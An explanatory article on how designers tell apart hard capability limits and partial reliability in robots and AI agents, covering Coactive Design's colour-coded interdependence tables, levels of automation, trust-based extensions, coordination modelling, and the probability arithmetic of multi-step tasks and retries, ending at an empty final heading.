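# Partial reliability and hard capability limits in autonomous systems, and how human-machine teaming reduces failures

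## Unable to do a task, or unreliable at it

An autonomous system is a machine that carries out a task without a person controlling each step. Examples include robot vacuum cleaners, driverless cars and spacecraft that plan their own manoeuvres. Such machines cannot do some tasks at all and can do others only some of the time. Designers have to plan for both problems, and one common approach is human-machine teaming, in which people and machines work on a task together and each can monitor, assist or correct the other.

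In *Coactive Design*, an article on designing robots as teammates, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014) illustrate the difference with three robots. One has no means of opening a door. Another can lift 50 pounds but needs help with anything heavier. A third recognises coffee mugs, but not always. Repeated attempts won't open the door or lift a 60-pound crate, but a robot that misses a mug may well recognise it on the next try.

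### Capacity and its limits

Johnson and colleagues use the word *capacity* for all the knowledge, skills, abilities and resources an actor needs to do an activity competently alone. Their example is a robot that fetches a can of soda. The robot needs skills (planning a path, avoiding obstacles, opening the refrigerator, picking up the can), knowledge of where the refrigerator is and what the right can looks like, and resources such as battery charge and time. Even with all those skills, the robot lacks the capacity to deliver the soda within 30 seconds if its top speed is too low.

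A *hard limit* is a shortfall in capacity that stops the machine from doing the task alone, however often it tries. The machine may have none of the required capacity, as with the door, or too little, as with the crate. *Partial reliability* means the machine can do the task alone but sometimes fails.

A machine is unable or unreliable only in relation to a particular task. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011), in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, illustrate this with the Urban Challenge, a driverless-vehicle competition held by DARPA, the US military research agency. Some of the vehicles could follow a road but could not deal with traffic, so they had a hard limit on the whole course but not on an empty road. Almost any machine counts as fully autonomous if its task is defined narrowly enough. A claim of capability therefore needs to include its *operating conditions*, the range of circumstances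 in which the capability is claimed or has been tested. Without them, an average success rate can mislead. A robot that can lift at most 50 pounds will look unreliable when working on crates of mixed weights, because it cannot lift the heavier ones.

These definitions don't specify a success rate for "competently", so a robot that finds the mug once in a hundred tries and one that misses it once in ten thousand both count as partially reliable, though few people would want to rely on them equally. Nearly every person and machine also fits the category, since none succeeds at everything indefinitely. A designer who has applied the label still has to find out the failure rate.

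### Why partial reliability stays hidden

A hard limit is usually obvious the first time a system tries the task. A robot that cannot open doors stops at a closed one and cannot finish its job without help, so the designer has to provide a person to open the door, a motor on the hinge, or a route without doors.

Partial reliability is harder to notice than complete inability. Suppose the robot recognises a mug nine times in ten, and each attempt is independent. It will then complete a five-mug demonstration without a mistake about 59 percent of the time. People who watch such a demonstration may reasonably conclude that the robot can recognise mugs, and give it the job. Because human help now seems optional, a team on a tight schedule can easily leave out the display that shows which object the robot has selected and the control for choosing a different one. If the robot later picks up a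 sugar bowl instead of a mug, a person in the room who could tell them apart at a glance has no way to correct it.

This argument is about incentives, and the published support for it is mostly expert observation. In 2011, Johnson and colleagues complained that researchers gave too little attention to optional help. In 2014, Johnson and colleagues wrote that much robotics work concerned relationships that are necessary because of a lack of capacity. Both are judgements by people who build such systems, who did not count how many designs leave out the means of help.

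Hard limits can also stay hidden if nobody tries the conditions in which they matter. In *The Seven Deadly Myths of “Autonomous Systems”*, Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues (2013) give the example of a household thermostat, which works unsupervised in a home but was not designed to be an outdoor sensor in Antarctica. They argue that self-sufficiency is always relative to a situation, and that software can perform superbly on its own in the circumstances its designer had in mind but fail badly when the context changes.

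### Brittleness

Engineers call a system brittle if it tends to fail abruptly when conditions differ slightly from those they designed or tested it for. Johnson and colleagues write of "potential brittleness due to reliability" when a performer is not perfectly reliable, but they give no formal definition. The phrase makes most sense as a description of the robot, person and task together. For example, if every later step depends on the robot finding the mug and nobody can step in, a single failure to find it ends the job.

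David Woods, a systems engineer at Ohio State University, uses "brittleness" more broadly in *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness* (2016), defining it as "a rapid fall off or collapse of performance" when events push a system beyond its boundaries. He argues that every system has such boundaries because its resources are finite and its environment varies. The boundaries may be sharp or blurred, they may move, and the people responsible for the system easily misjudge where they lie.

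Woods calls the opposite of brittleness *graceful extensibility*, a system's ability to extend its performance beyond its usual limits by bringing in new resources, relationships and priorities. A hospital emergency room does this after a mass-casualty event. Woods also defines brittleness in terms closer to something an engineer could measure. A system reaches *saturation* when responding to current demands has used up its room for manoeuvre, and it is brittle if it has too little graceful extensibility to manage the risk of saturation. An emergency room with every bed full may still be treating all its patients well, but it has little capacity left for new ones.

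Partial reliability and brittleness in this wider sense can occur separately. Suppose one robot misses one mug in ten at random, in any light and any kitchen. It is unreliable, but its performance does not collapse under any particular condition. A second robot never misses under the laboratory's lamps but misses nearly every mug at dusk, so it is brittle despite its perfect test record. More trials under the lamps would improve the estimate of the first robot's failure rate without showing how the second behaves at dusk. The robots also need different human help, because a person must watch the first all the time, while the second needs someone who knows that the light is fading.

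People make brittleness harder to see. In a plenary lecture, *The Discovery of Graceful Extensibility*, Woods reports that systems as designed have repeatedly been found to be more brittle than their stakeholders realise, yet to fail less often than that brittleness would suggest, because people in various roles adapt and fill the gaps. A good operating record may therefore owe a lot to operators whose work no design document mentions. If a manager credits the record to the machine alone and cuts staff, the failures those people were compensating for will become visible. Woods warns that organisations under pressure to produce can undercut the resources that kept them going.

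Woods argues that finite resources and continuous change give every system a boundary, where surprises are inevitable. He says others have played the problem down because they expect the next advance in AI or control theory to produce systems without brittle limits. His argument is hard to dispute, but it does not establish how far ordinary work lies from the boundary. A better algorithm may move the boundary far enough that a particular user seldom reaches it. Whether it does depends on the machine and its operating conditions.

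### Performers, supporters and the means of helping

In a team, the *performer* is the member mainly doing a step, and a *supporter* is a member who could help with it. The machine can take either role. A person may identify the mug for a robot, and a robot may work out the shortest route for a person much faster than the person could.

Support is *required* when the task cannot be done without it, as when someone has to open a door or take the other end of a crate, and *optional* when it only makes the task more reliable or efficient. The research literature calls the underlying relationships hard and soft interdependence. Optional support includes much of what colleagues do for each other without thinking, such as offering to pick up a prescription on the way past the drug store or mentioning that it has started to rain. Johnson and colleagues report an impression from experience that good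 teams often differ from great ones in how well they manage optional support.

Help of either kind depends on three properties of the teammates:

- *Observability* is being able to see what a teammate is doing. A colleague who phones to say that she is running late has made her progress observable.
- *Predictability* is being able to anticipate what a teammate will do. Two people carrying a sofa upstairs can agree beforehand to stop at the landing, and each can then plan around the other's pause.
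- *Directability* is being able to influence what a teammate does. An order does this, and so does a call of "watch your step", which changes where the hearer puts a foot.

In the example of the robot and the sugar bowl, a person can prevent the mistake only if she sees which object the robot has selected, knows that it will pause before it grasps, and can select another object. If she has a camera view but no control, she can only watch the error happen. Even with a control, she will probably be too late if the robot doesn't pause.

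Johnson and colleagues ask designers to provide just enough of all three to support the relationships they have chosen to support, and warn that too much information can be as big a problem as too little. Those relationships also create new needs. A blind person with a guide dog gets help with navigation but must now control where the dog leads. Similarly, when a person is teamed with an unreliable robot, somebody must watch, interpret and respond, and each of these adds a step that can go wrong.

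### Task allocation and levels of automation

Earlier design methods mostly began with a different question, that of who should do which task. In 1951, Fitts and colleagues listed what people do better and what machines do better, and later researchers nicknamed the list MABA-MABA ("men are better at, machines are better at"). Such comparisons led to *function allocation*, which assigns each function of a system to a person or a machine. The method needs good performance data. In a reply to the researcher Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning recall that Fitts and colleagues saw the need for a research programme to produce such data. In 1985, Price was still criticising allocation methods for assuming that the data would exist.

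In 1978, after studying remotely operated underwater robots, Sheridan and Verplank described ten *levels of automation*. In the condensed list that most later authors reproduce, the person does everything at level 1. At level 5 the computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves, at level 6 the person has a limited time to veto it, and at level 10 the computer decides everything and ignores the person. They also proposed *supervisory control*, in which people hand tasks to machines and then monitor them. Because the person may perform better in some situations and the machine in others, later researchers developed *adjustable autonomy*, in which the system decides during operation what to automate and how much.

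In 2011, Johnson and colleagues raised several objections to Sheridan and Verplank's levels of automation. The levels do not form a true order. A computer that only collects the options seems to rank low, but if it filters them and the person has no other source, it largely determines the choice. Sheridan and Verplank wrote their table for a single decision step, and later users applied it to whole missions in which people and machines act at the same time. Designers who automate one subtask also change what everyone else in the system has to know and do, so they cannot simply swap a machine in for a person. Allocating tasks between people and machines also leaves out these effects. Johnson and colleagues quote March, Simon and Guetzkow's remark that the assignment problem, taken literally, eliminates problems of coordination.

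Some of this criticism applies more to the condensed list than to Sheridan and Verplank's original, which set human and computer functions side by side with arrows between them. They expected the need for interaction to grow as computers improved. Sheridan later remarked that people had taken the levels more seriously than expected. The critics are also closely connected, since Johnson, Bradshaw and Hoffman co-wrote both the 2011 and the 2013 articles. But a task force of the US Defense Science Board, which advises the Department of Defense, recommended that the department abandon the debate over definitions of levels. According to Bradshaw and colleagues, its members unanimously found the definitions irrelevant to the real problems and successes they had examined.

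Allocation would give mug recognition to either the unreliable robot or the person, and if the robot got it, the plan would ignore the person's ability to help. A level of automation would at least settle whether the robot must ask before it grasps, but asking for approval doesn't help much if the person cannot judge what she is approving. When Johnson and colleagues reworked a level from the Sheridan-Verplank scheme, they noted that to approve an action, the person needs the computer to tell her the action, the reasoning behind it and the computer's level of confidence. Their 2014 method extends this to every step of a task and uses colours to rate how well each team member can perform the step and how well the others can support it.

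## Interdependence analysis: a table that rates both kinds of shortfall

Johnson and colleagues' 2014 method, Coactive Design, uses an *interdependence analysis table* as its main tool. Each row describes something the task requires, and the columns list the team members who could do it and those who could help. The designer colours each cell according to how well that member could fill that role. Hard limits and partial reliability get different colours, so the designer has to decide which one the machine has and look for possible help in either case.

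The designer uses the table to identify relationships worth supporting. She then chooses and builds ways to support them, and checks how each addition has affected the rest of the system. Johnson and colleagues expect her to repeat these steps several times.

### Setting out the task and the team

The analysis begins with hierarchical task analysis, a long-established technique in which an analyst splits a task into subtasks until each is small enough to examine. Next to each subtask, the designer lists the capacities it requires, including what someone must sense, interpret, decide and physically do. One subtask may need several rows. To pick up a soda can, for example, a robot has to recognise the right can, position its hand and close its grip. If all of this were in one row, it would have a single colour, and nobody could tell whether the problem was the robot's vision or its hand.

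She also needs a list of the team members, by name or role, and some knowledge of their abilities and the situation they will work in. She enters one member as the performer and the others as supporters, and this set of columns is one *role alternative*. She then fills in a new set with a different member as the performer. A team of one robot and one person has two alternatives, one in which the robot performs and the person supports, and one in which they switch roles.

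The swap is useful because doing a step and helping with it take different abilities. Someone who can't carry a heavy crate alone may still be able to steady one end of it. The swap also makes the designer consider how the machine could help the person, which she might overlook if she sees the person only as a backup. Johnson and colleagues built on a model of human-robot collaboration in which the person makes up for the robot's weaknesses, and one of their changes was to let each help the other.

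### The two colour keys

A colour in a performer's column means something different from the same colour in a supporter's column.

| Colour | In a performer's column | In a supporter's column |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Can do the step | Help may make the step more efficient |
| Yellow | Can do the step, but less than fully reliably | Help may make the step more reliable |
| Orange | Has some of the capacity, but not enough | The step requires this help |
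| Red | Has none of the capacity | Can give no help |

Yellow in a performer's column marks partial reliability, while orange and red mark hard limits. A robot that sometimes misses a mug gets yellow, a robot that can lift only 50 pounds gets orange for heavier crates, and a robot that cannot open a door gets red.

The performer's colours run from good to bad, while the supporter's colours show the reason for helping. A person who could stop a robot from making a serious mistake gets yellow, and a person who could only save it a few seconds gets green. A reader who assumes that green means "good" will therefore misread the supporter columns.

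In *Understanding Human-Autonomy Teaming through Interdependence Analysis*, Johnson, Vignati and Duran (2018) added to the key. Among other changes, they used orange for assumptions that limit a skill to one context, which brings some of the operating conditions into the table. Suppose a robot opens doors without fail as long as they have lever handles. Under the original key, a designer thinking only of lever handles might colour the cell green. The addition gives her a reason to colour it orange and to ask who will open a door with a round knob.

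### Reading the pattern

After colouring the cells, the designer compares each performer with the available supporters. Johnson and colleagues advise looking for members who lack a capacity that another member can provide, members whose unreliable work another member can supplement, and members whose abilities overlap.

If the performer's cell is orange and a supporter's is also orange, the team needs the supporter's help to do the step, and the design has to provide for it. If the performer is orange and every supporter is red, this arrangement cannot work. The designer has to try another role alternative, improve the machine, add someone to the team or drop the step.

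Designers are most likely to neglect the case of a yellow performer with a yellow supporter, because the help is optional. The table gives that help its own cell, so a designer who leaves it out does so knowingly. When the performer is yellow and every supporter is red, nobody can help, and the only remedy is to make the performer more reliable. Johnson and colleagues faced a similar case in a DARPA robotics competition, where a remote operator could do little to keep a walking robot balanced, so they worked hard on the walking software.

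When both members are yellow as performers and as supporters, the designer can let either attempt the step and let each assist the other, so the team has another way to proceed if one attempt fails. This flexibility requires extra controls and displays, and the designer can't judge from the colours whether it justifies them.

### A robot that asks whether an obstacle is passable

Johnson and colleagues use an example from Fong's 2001 thesis on remotely operated vehicles to show how to turn the table's colours into requirements. Fong's robot could avoid obstacles on its own, but it was not fully reliable at judging whether an obstacle was passable. It could ask a person questions such as "Are these rocks?" or "Can I drive through?" If no answer came in time, it decided for itself.

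With the robot as performer, the cell for interpreting obstacles is yellow. The person's cell is also yellow, because her judgement can make the robot's more reliable. Suppose the designer decides to support this relationship. Three requirements follow:

- *Observability*: the person has to be able to see the obstacle, since she cannot interpret what she cannot sense.
- *Predictability*: the robot has to notify her when it needs help, before it proceeds.
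- *Directability*: her interpretation has to change what the robot does next.

Fong met all three requirements with a handheld computer. Whenever the robot was unsure about an obstacle, the device showed an image of it and a yes-or-no question, and the answer determined whether the robot drove on. Johnson and colleagues judge a solution mainly by whether it meets the requirements. Fong's does, and they note that other designs would also have worked.

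The time limit suits a yellow cell. The robot can usually judge for itself, so if the person is busy, it can carry on using its own less reliable judgement. If the cell were orange because the robot could not interpret some kind of obstacle at all, the robot would have to stop and wait.

Fong's design also relies on the robot's ability to recognise when it is uncertain, which deserves its own row. If the robot confidently mistakes a ditch full of tall grass for flat ground, it never asks the person about it, so she can't help, however good she may be at interpreting pictures of ditches. A designer who rated only the interpretation of obstacles would miss this problem, despite having two yellow cells and a working question-and-answer screen.

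Johnson and colleagues find the same three needs, observability, predictability and directability, in a field study by Stubbs, Hinds and Wettergreen (2007) of a science team working with a robot in a desert. The scientists could not watch the robot carry out their commands, which would have helped them work out what had gone wrong. They had trouble understanding why it made certain decisions, and they had no authority over actions that only the robot could perform. Stubbs and her co-authors did not use the three terms, so the match is a later interpretation, but it suggests that the categories describe problems other researchers had found independently.

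### Aircraft collision avoidance

Fong's robot had one unreliable step, but the 2018 paper's example of aircraft collision avoidance has both kinds of shortfall in the same task. The automation has a hard limit because it cannot sense aircraft without transponders, the radio devices that report an aircraft's presence to others. It is also only partially reliable, because it may misjudge a manoeuvre.

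Suppose that a pilot is on board and can look out of the window. The colour keys then give ratings like these:

| Step | Automation performs | Pilot supports | Pilot performs | Automation supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detect the other aircraft | Orange: only those with transponders | Orange: required for the rest | Yellow: may miss one | Yellow: can point out those with transponders |
| Choose a manoeuvre | Yellow: may misjudge | Yellow: may catch a poor choice | Yellow: may misjudge | Yellow: can suggest one |

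The two shortfalls lead to different requirements. To make up for the hard limit, the pilot has to keep looking outside whenever an aircraft without a transponder might be near. She cannot wait for a request, as Fong's operator could, because the automation has no information that would trigger one. She needs to see which aircraft the automation is tracking so she can notice when one outside her window is missing from the display. She also has to know in advance that the missing ones will be those without transponders, and she needs a way to act on what she sees.

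Because the automation's choice of manoeuvre is unreliable, she needs to see the proposed manoeuvre and the traffic it is based on, know when the automation will begin it, and be able to change or cancel it. She needs all this early enough to act on it. If the two aircraft are seconds apart, her yellow cell may overstate how much she can help, because she needs time to think in order to catch a poor choice.

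A designer can also use the table to trace *workflows*, the ways a team could complete the whole task. Here either member can perform either step, so there are four allocations. All four are available when the other aircraft has a transponder. When it has none, the two in which the automation detects the aircraft are unavailable unless the pilot steps in. In the remaining two, the pilot detects the aircraft and either the pilot or the automation chooses the manoeuvre.

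The last route looks workable in the table, but the automation would need the other aircraft's position, height and speed, and the pilot has only seen it through a window. Unless the designer gives her a way to enter that information in time, the route can't be used, and she would have to handle both steps alone when the other aircraft has no transponder. The ratings of individual steps don't show this problem because it occurs in the handover between them.

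### Revising the table as the design changes

Every form of help changes the system that the designer has rated, so Johnson and colleagues want the designer to check each addition against the whole table. They relate this to what Christoffersen and Woods called the "substitution myth", the mistaken belief that a machine can take over part of a job without altering the rest of it. Fong's handheld computer, for instance, adds work for the person using it, who must notice the robot's question, stop what she is doing and examine the picture. If she serves several robots, a question from one may delay her answer to another.

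Ratings also depend on equipment that may not exist yet. A remote operator cannot see anything near the robot until someone builds an interface that sends her sensor data. Her cell for recognising an object starts red and may turn green once she has a video feed. Johnson and colleagues write that the table has to change with the design, and an early table can be misleading if nobody updates it.

One mechanism can serve several relationships. A teammate can learn from periodic progress reports both how the work is going and when it has finished, so the designer may not need a separate signal for completion. Johnson and colleagues admit that choosing mechanisms will probably remain more of an art than a science. Once the relationships look acceptable, they recommend the usual human factors and performance tests, which the table does not replace.

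### What a colour leaves out

Yellow covers a wide range of reliability. A robot that succeeds in 60 percent of attempts and one that succeeds in 99.9 percent both get yellow, although in a thousand attempts the first fails about 400 times and the second about once. Someone has to stand ready beside the first robot all day, while a person watching the second might wait weeks for a failure and be looking elsewhere when it came. Their rows in the table could look identical even though the two robots call for different staffing and different displays.

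The boundary between green and yellow is also uncertain. Since no machine is perfectly reliable, a designer has to choose a success rate above which a step counts as green. The 2014 key doesn't give one, so two designers could agree about a robot's performance and still colour the same step differently.

A colour also doesn't indicate how bad a failure would be. Fong's robot could stop at a bush it might have driven through, which wastes a little time, or drive into a hole, which might end its mission. Both errors belong in the same yellow cell. The designer can split the row in two to separate them, but she can follow the colour key without doing so.

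The colors also don't show the conditions under which a robot fails. The robot that misses one mug in ten in any light gets yellow, and so does the one that fails only at dusk, if a designer averages its results. The 2018 use of orange helps with the robot that fails at dusk, because good light is an assumption that confines its skill to one context. But orange then covers both a robot that is too weak to lift a crate and one that works perfectly in the right light. The weak robot needs extra lifting power, while the other needs somebody to notice when the light is fading.

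Because the designer rates each cell separately, the colours also cannot show whether the person and the machine tend to fail on the same cases. If fog hides an obstacle from the robot's camera, a person watching the camera's picture may miss it too. Two yellow cells would look like a useful partnership even if neither member could correct the other in fog.

A designer can fix most of this by writing more in the cell. For an imaginary obstacle detector, she might enter "yellow: 27 of 30 obstacles, daylight, dry ground; a wrong 'passable' may strand the robot". A reader would then know the success rate, how few trials it is based on, the test conditions and the possible consequence of an error. The table would take longer to fill in and be harder to read at a glance, and quick reading is the main reason for using colours.

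Such an entry requires test results, which the developers of the table acknowledge a planned system doesn't have. They say that ratings of planned systems are necessarily subjective, while designers can rate existing systems from data. Subjective ratings are reasonable in early design, when a rough guess may be enough to show that a robot will need help with doors. They are harder to justify for a yellow cell, because a designer can often infer a hard limit from a specification, such as a motor's maximum load, but can seldom infer a failure rate that way. The ratings are therefore likely to be weakest for partial reliability, which demonstrations also tend to miss. If a team builds the machine and keeps the early colours without testing them, the table will be a poor record of what the machine can do.

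### Time and expertise

The effort of filling in the table grows quickly with the size of the team. If every member can perform every step, a team of *m* members has *m* role alternatives, each with *m* columns, so a task with *r* rows needs *r* × *m*² ratings. A task with twenty rows needs 80 ratings for one person and one robot, and 500 for a team of five. Designers can leave out plainly impossible alternatives, but only if they know enough to recognise them.

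Johnson and colleagues can answer the objection about time from experience. They had nine months to prepare for the DARPA competition and report that the analysis saved them time because it led them to avoid difficult perception software for jobs an operator could do easily. They also argue that it helps designers focus on the problems and opportunities likely to bring the greatest benefit. This is the team's account of its own method, and no comparable team built the same system without the table, so the size of the saving is unknown.

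The need for expertise is a harder problem, because the designer must start from a task analysis and know what the people and the machines can do in the situation she expects. Johnson and colleagues say that they left out some caveats and nuances to keep the method simple to follow. They concede that a creative designer could have invented their mechanisms without it, but they claim that the method is repeatable and supplies criteria for judging a design. A direct test would be to have several groups analyse the same system separately and compare their tables, but the 2014 article describes a single team's design work.

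### Adding trust, willingness and permission

The colour keys rate only capacity. A team member who has the capacity for a step may still be unwilling or not permitted to do it. In *Interdependence and trust analysis (ITA)*, Centeio Jorge, Jonker and Tielman (2024) report that Johnson and Bradshaw extended the table in 2021 to include trust. Centeio Jorge and colleagues criticise this extension for considering trust only in the performer and for treating trust as a single quality, when designers could assess its components more easily.

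Their own framework, which they developed at Delft University of Technology, has three questions about each possible performer. *Can* it do the task? *Will* it choose to? Do *external factors*, such as rules, resources and surroundings, allow it? The user answers each question with a tick or a cross for the person alone, the machine alone, and the two together. A single cross makes a performer infeasible.

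These answers determine which of five team configurations are feasible: the person alone, the person with optional support, the machine alone, the machine with optional support, or both together because neither can do the task alone. This assumes that if two members can do a task jointly, each can also support the other. The user then chooses among the feasible configurations without guidance from the table.

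The worked example is a person and a machine making fries. Safety rules forbid the machine to hold a knife, so the person has to do all the chopping without help. She is willing to peel potatoes, but not alone, so she can't be an independent performer for that task, though she could still share it. She doesn't know how to fry and is afraid of getting burnt, so she gets crosses for both ability and willingness. The original colour key would have no obvious way to show the knife rule, since the machine might be able to chop.

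Centeio Jorge and colleagues tried out an earlier version in two interviews, each with a pair of researchers in human-machine interaction. That version used colours and had 24 cells per task. The participants found it slow to fill in, disliked the colour code and thought some of the categories might overlap. In the current version, the user fills in nine cells per task, using ticks and crosses instead of colours.

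Five people then used the shorter table in an online focus group. Two were firefighters whose department already operates a remotely controlled robot, and the other three were researchers. They had twenty minutes to analyse how a firefighter and a more autonomous version of the robot might find people in a burning building. Four of the five said the table would support planning, and they agreed on the final result. They also spent much of the session working out what the terms meant. One participant thought steering the robot by remote control sounded like human support, while another considered it a joint action.

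That disagreement matters for the original method too, because it also depends on separating performers from supporters. Centeio Jorge and colleagues suggest splitting the task further. Either team member could choose where the robot should go next, but only the robot can move through the building. Listing these as two tasks makes the roles clearer but the table longer.

Some participants also wanted criteria for choosing among feasible configurations, such as the consequences of giving a task to the machine. Others pointed out that the answers change with the context, and one said the table would not suit rapidly changing situations. Two wanted to give answers other than yes or no.

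The wish for finer answers matters here because the switch to ticks and crosses removed the yellow cell. A robot that finds nine people out of ten in a smoky room must be marked either reliable, with a tick, or incapable, with a cross. The configuration "machine with optional support" remains available, but the table doesn't show whether the support is meant to save time or to find the tenth person. The Delft framework therefore improves on the colour table for permission and willingness but handles partial reliability less well. A designer who cares about both could keep the colours for capacity and add the questions about permission and willingness beside them.

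In the study's evaluation, a small group of informed people could use the table and mostly found it helpful. Nobody built a team from the results or compared such a team with one designed another way, so the study provides no evidence on whether the analysis prevents failures.

### Simulating coordination over time

A table also doesn't show how demands on the person change over time. The cells for Fong's robot would be yellow both on open ground and in a field of rubble. Suppose the robot asks one question an hour on open ground, which the person can easily answer. In the rubble it might ask six in two minutes. She would run out of time on several, leaving the robot to rely on its own judgement where the obstacles are most confusing.

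IJtsma and Hargis (2025), in *A Graph-Based Conceptual Modeling Framework to Design for Human–Robot Coordination*, make this objection to existing design frameworks in general. They argue that these frameworks rely on static diagrams and so do not capture how coordination demands rise and fall. They credit Coactive Design with a structured approach, but say that it does not explicitly model the work of coordinating and does not scale as well to teams with many people and machines. They propose the Joint Strategy Analysis Toolkit as an alternative.

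The toolkit represents work as a network with two kinds of node. *Functions* are things an agent might do, such as searching a room. *Resources* are the physical objects and pieces of information that functions use, change or produce. Arrows run only from functions to resources or from resources to functions, so the network is a directed bipartite graph, G = (U, V, E), where U is the set of functions, V the set of resources and E the set of arrows. If a robot produces a map that a person needs to choose a route, the map is a resource node linking the two functions, and the person depends on the robot for it.

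The designer assigns functions to agents according to whether an agent is competent to carry out the function, has authority to do so and is responsible for the outcome. Each agent's role then forms a smaller network within the whole one, and the places where these networks meet show who depends on whom. The designer can follow the arrows from a proposed change to find distant effects that would be hard to spot in a table of several hundred coloured cells.

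The model represents coordination with its own nodes, in layers separate from the main task. For example, an operator's awareness of a robot's battery level is a coordination resource, and checking the battery would be a function that renews it. The model represents this checking as work that takes time and may compete with other work, whereas the colour table lists it only as something the person must be able to do. A designer can run the model as a simulation to see when these demands pile up and to try other ways of dividing the task.

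IJtsma and Hargis demonstrate the toolkit with a case study in disaster robotics. They intend it for exploring designs at an early stage, not for verification or validation, which establish that a system meets its specification and serves its intended use. A simulated operator who keeps up with every question is not evidence that a real one would. The simulation also depends on expert judgement, as the table does, because a designer must enter the functions, resources and dependencies. It can show the consequences of those judgements over an hour of work, but someone still has to find out how often the robot misreads an obstacle.

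## The arithmetic of unreliable steps and human backup

A designer who knows how often each step fails can estimate how often the whole task will succeed, how much a second attempt would help, and whether a human backup would prevent more failures than it causes. The calculations are mostly multiplication, but they can be badly wrong if failures tend to occur together.

### Steps in series

Suppose a robot needs ten steps to deliver a mug, succeeds at each step 95 percent of the time and cannot recover from a mistake. Out of 100 deliveries, about 95 get past the first step and about 90 past the second. Only about 60 get past the tenth. If each of *n* steps succeeds with probability *p*, whatever happens in the others, then

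P(all steps succeed) = *p*ⁿ = 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60.

If the steps have different success rates, the designer multiplies them together to get the chance of completing the whole task. She can also work backwards from a target. To complete a ten-step task 90 percent of the time, the robot has to succeed at each step about 99 percent of the time. That rate is too low for a long task. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) gives the example of 69 steps at 99 percent each, where the chance of completing them all is below one half.

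Real tasks can go worse than the formula predicts. According to *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), robots often fail when they chain behaviours they have learned reliably one at a time, because one behaviour can leave the robot in a bad position for the next. For example, a robot might pick up a mug securely by the handle and then be unable to hang it on a hook.

Tasks can also succeed more often than the multiplication rule predicts. *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 AI models as software agents, programs that carry out tasks by operating other software. The agents were given jobs such as renewing an expired login or correcting a rejected request, singly or in chains of up to 20. The multiplication rule, applied to the single-job results, predicted 41.4 percent success on chains of 20. The agents achieved 74.4 percent on the nine such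 chains that at least one model completed.

Wan and colleagues, at the software company Postman, offer two explanations for the gap. They graded only the end of a chain and the earlier results it depended on, so an agent could make some mistakes along the way and still pass. An agent that handled the early jobs well also tended to handle the later ones well, which concentrated the failures in fewer runs. The team does not say how much of the gap each one explains.

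The formula also leaves out recovery. A robot that notices it has dropped the mug and picks it up again may lose only a few seconds. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* models this with three probabilities: that an agent makes an error, that it repairs the error, and that an unrepaired error ends the run. Whether an agent gets through a long run depends mainly on how often it detects and repairs its errors.

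Multiplying a constant success rate for each step is still a fair first approximation for many tasks. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) compared several curves for how agents' success declines as tasks get longer, and a constant proportional decline fitted best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. In the other eight, success followed a threshold or cliff curve, with strong models staying nearly perfect up to a critical length. Tests on only short versions of those tasks would not have revealed the drop.

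### What a short demonstration leaves open

The same formula gives the 59 percent chance that a robot with 90 percent reliability completes a five-mug demonstration without a mistake. Other robots would pass at these rates:

| Success rate per attempt | Chance of 5 successes in 5 | Chance of 20 successes in 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | Almost none |
| 70% | 17% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 59% | 12% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% |

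Five successes are good evidence that a robot doesn't fail half the time, but they do little to distinguish a 90 percent success rate from a 99 percent one. Over a thousand mugs, a robot would fail about 100 times at the first rate and about 10 times at the second. An audience would have to watch 29 attempts to have a 95 percent chance of seeing the 90 percent robot fail at least once. A robot's perfect record in 20 trials is still compatible with a true success rate as low as 83.2 percent, the lower 95 percent confidence bound given in *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI for robots and other machines.

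These figures assume that the conditions for each attempt are drawn independently from those the robot meets in use, but a demonstration usually takes place in one room on one afternoon. The robot that recognises mugs only in good light also succeeds 90 percent of the time on average if dusk makes up a tenth of its working time. If the organisers pick a random moment for the five-mug demonstration and the light stays the same throughout, this robot has a 90 percent chance of passing. If they hold the demonstration under bright lamps, the robot is certain to pass.

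### A second attempt

If a robot misses one mug in ten at random, one retry raises its success rate from 90 to 99 percent, because the chance that it misses twice in a row is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 percent. If the attempts are independent and a failed one does no damage, a robot with probability *p* of success on each attempt will succeed within *k* attempts with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

Retrying doesn't help the robot that fails at dusk. Its overall success rate stays at 90 percent whether it makes two attempts or twenty, because it is just as dark each time. The robot has a hard limit at dusk, even though its average looks like partial reliability. It needs a lamp, another kind of sensor or a person who can see the mug.

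Most machines probably fall between these extremes. Let *q* be the chance of failure in a particular condition. The chance that two attempts in that condition both fail is *q*², and averaging this over all conditions gives

P(both attempts fail) = (average *q*)² + variance of *q*.

The variance measures how much the failure rate differs between conditions. If a robot fails 2 percent of the time in four-fifths of its conditions and 42 percent of the time in the rest, its average failure rate is again 10 percent. If it retries once in the same condition, both attempts fail about 3.6 percent of the time. Its success rate is therefore about 96.4 percent, below the 99 percent it would reach if it failed 10 percent of the time in every condition.

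Sanders, Danielczuk and colleagues (2020), in *Non-Markov Policies to Reduce Sequential Failures in Robot Bin Picking*, studied a robot whose retries often failed for the same reason. It picked objects out of a bin with either a suction cup or a pair of jaws, and chose each grasp only from the current camera image. When the suction cup failed to lift a piece of porous fabric, whose pores the depth camera could not detect, the bin looked the same, so the robot tried the same grasp again. The system was about 95 percent reliable on standard objects, but only 27 percent reliable on twelve objects that the researchers chose because they caused trouble.

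Sanders and colleagues then gave the robot a memory of its failures. After a failed pick, the most successful version tried the other gripper near the same spot and, if that failed too, avoided the spot. Over ten bins of the twelve objects, its rate rose from 81.4 to 168.3 successful picks an hour. At the 12 seconds per attempt they assumed, its success rate rose from 27 to 56 percent. The objects were selected for their difficulty, so the gain would be much smaller in an ordinary bin.

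A robot can recover from a failure without a second tool if it remembers what has already failed. *MemBodied* (2026) describes a robot that had to insert two batteries and then find an orientation that worked. In runs where both batteries went in, a version without memory finished the task 8 times out of 20, while a version that remembered its failed attempts finished 20 times out of 23, usually with one more attempt. *Dr. Grasp-RL* (2026) reports that a robot hand's successful retries often involved a changed grasp, which is consistent with the hand choosing new contact points rather than repeating its first motion.

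### Telling the two kinds of failure apart

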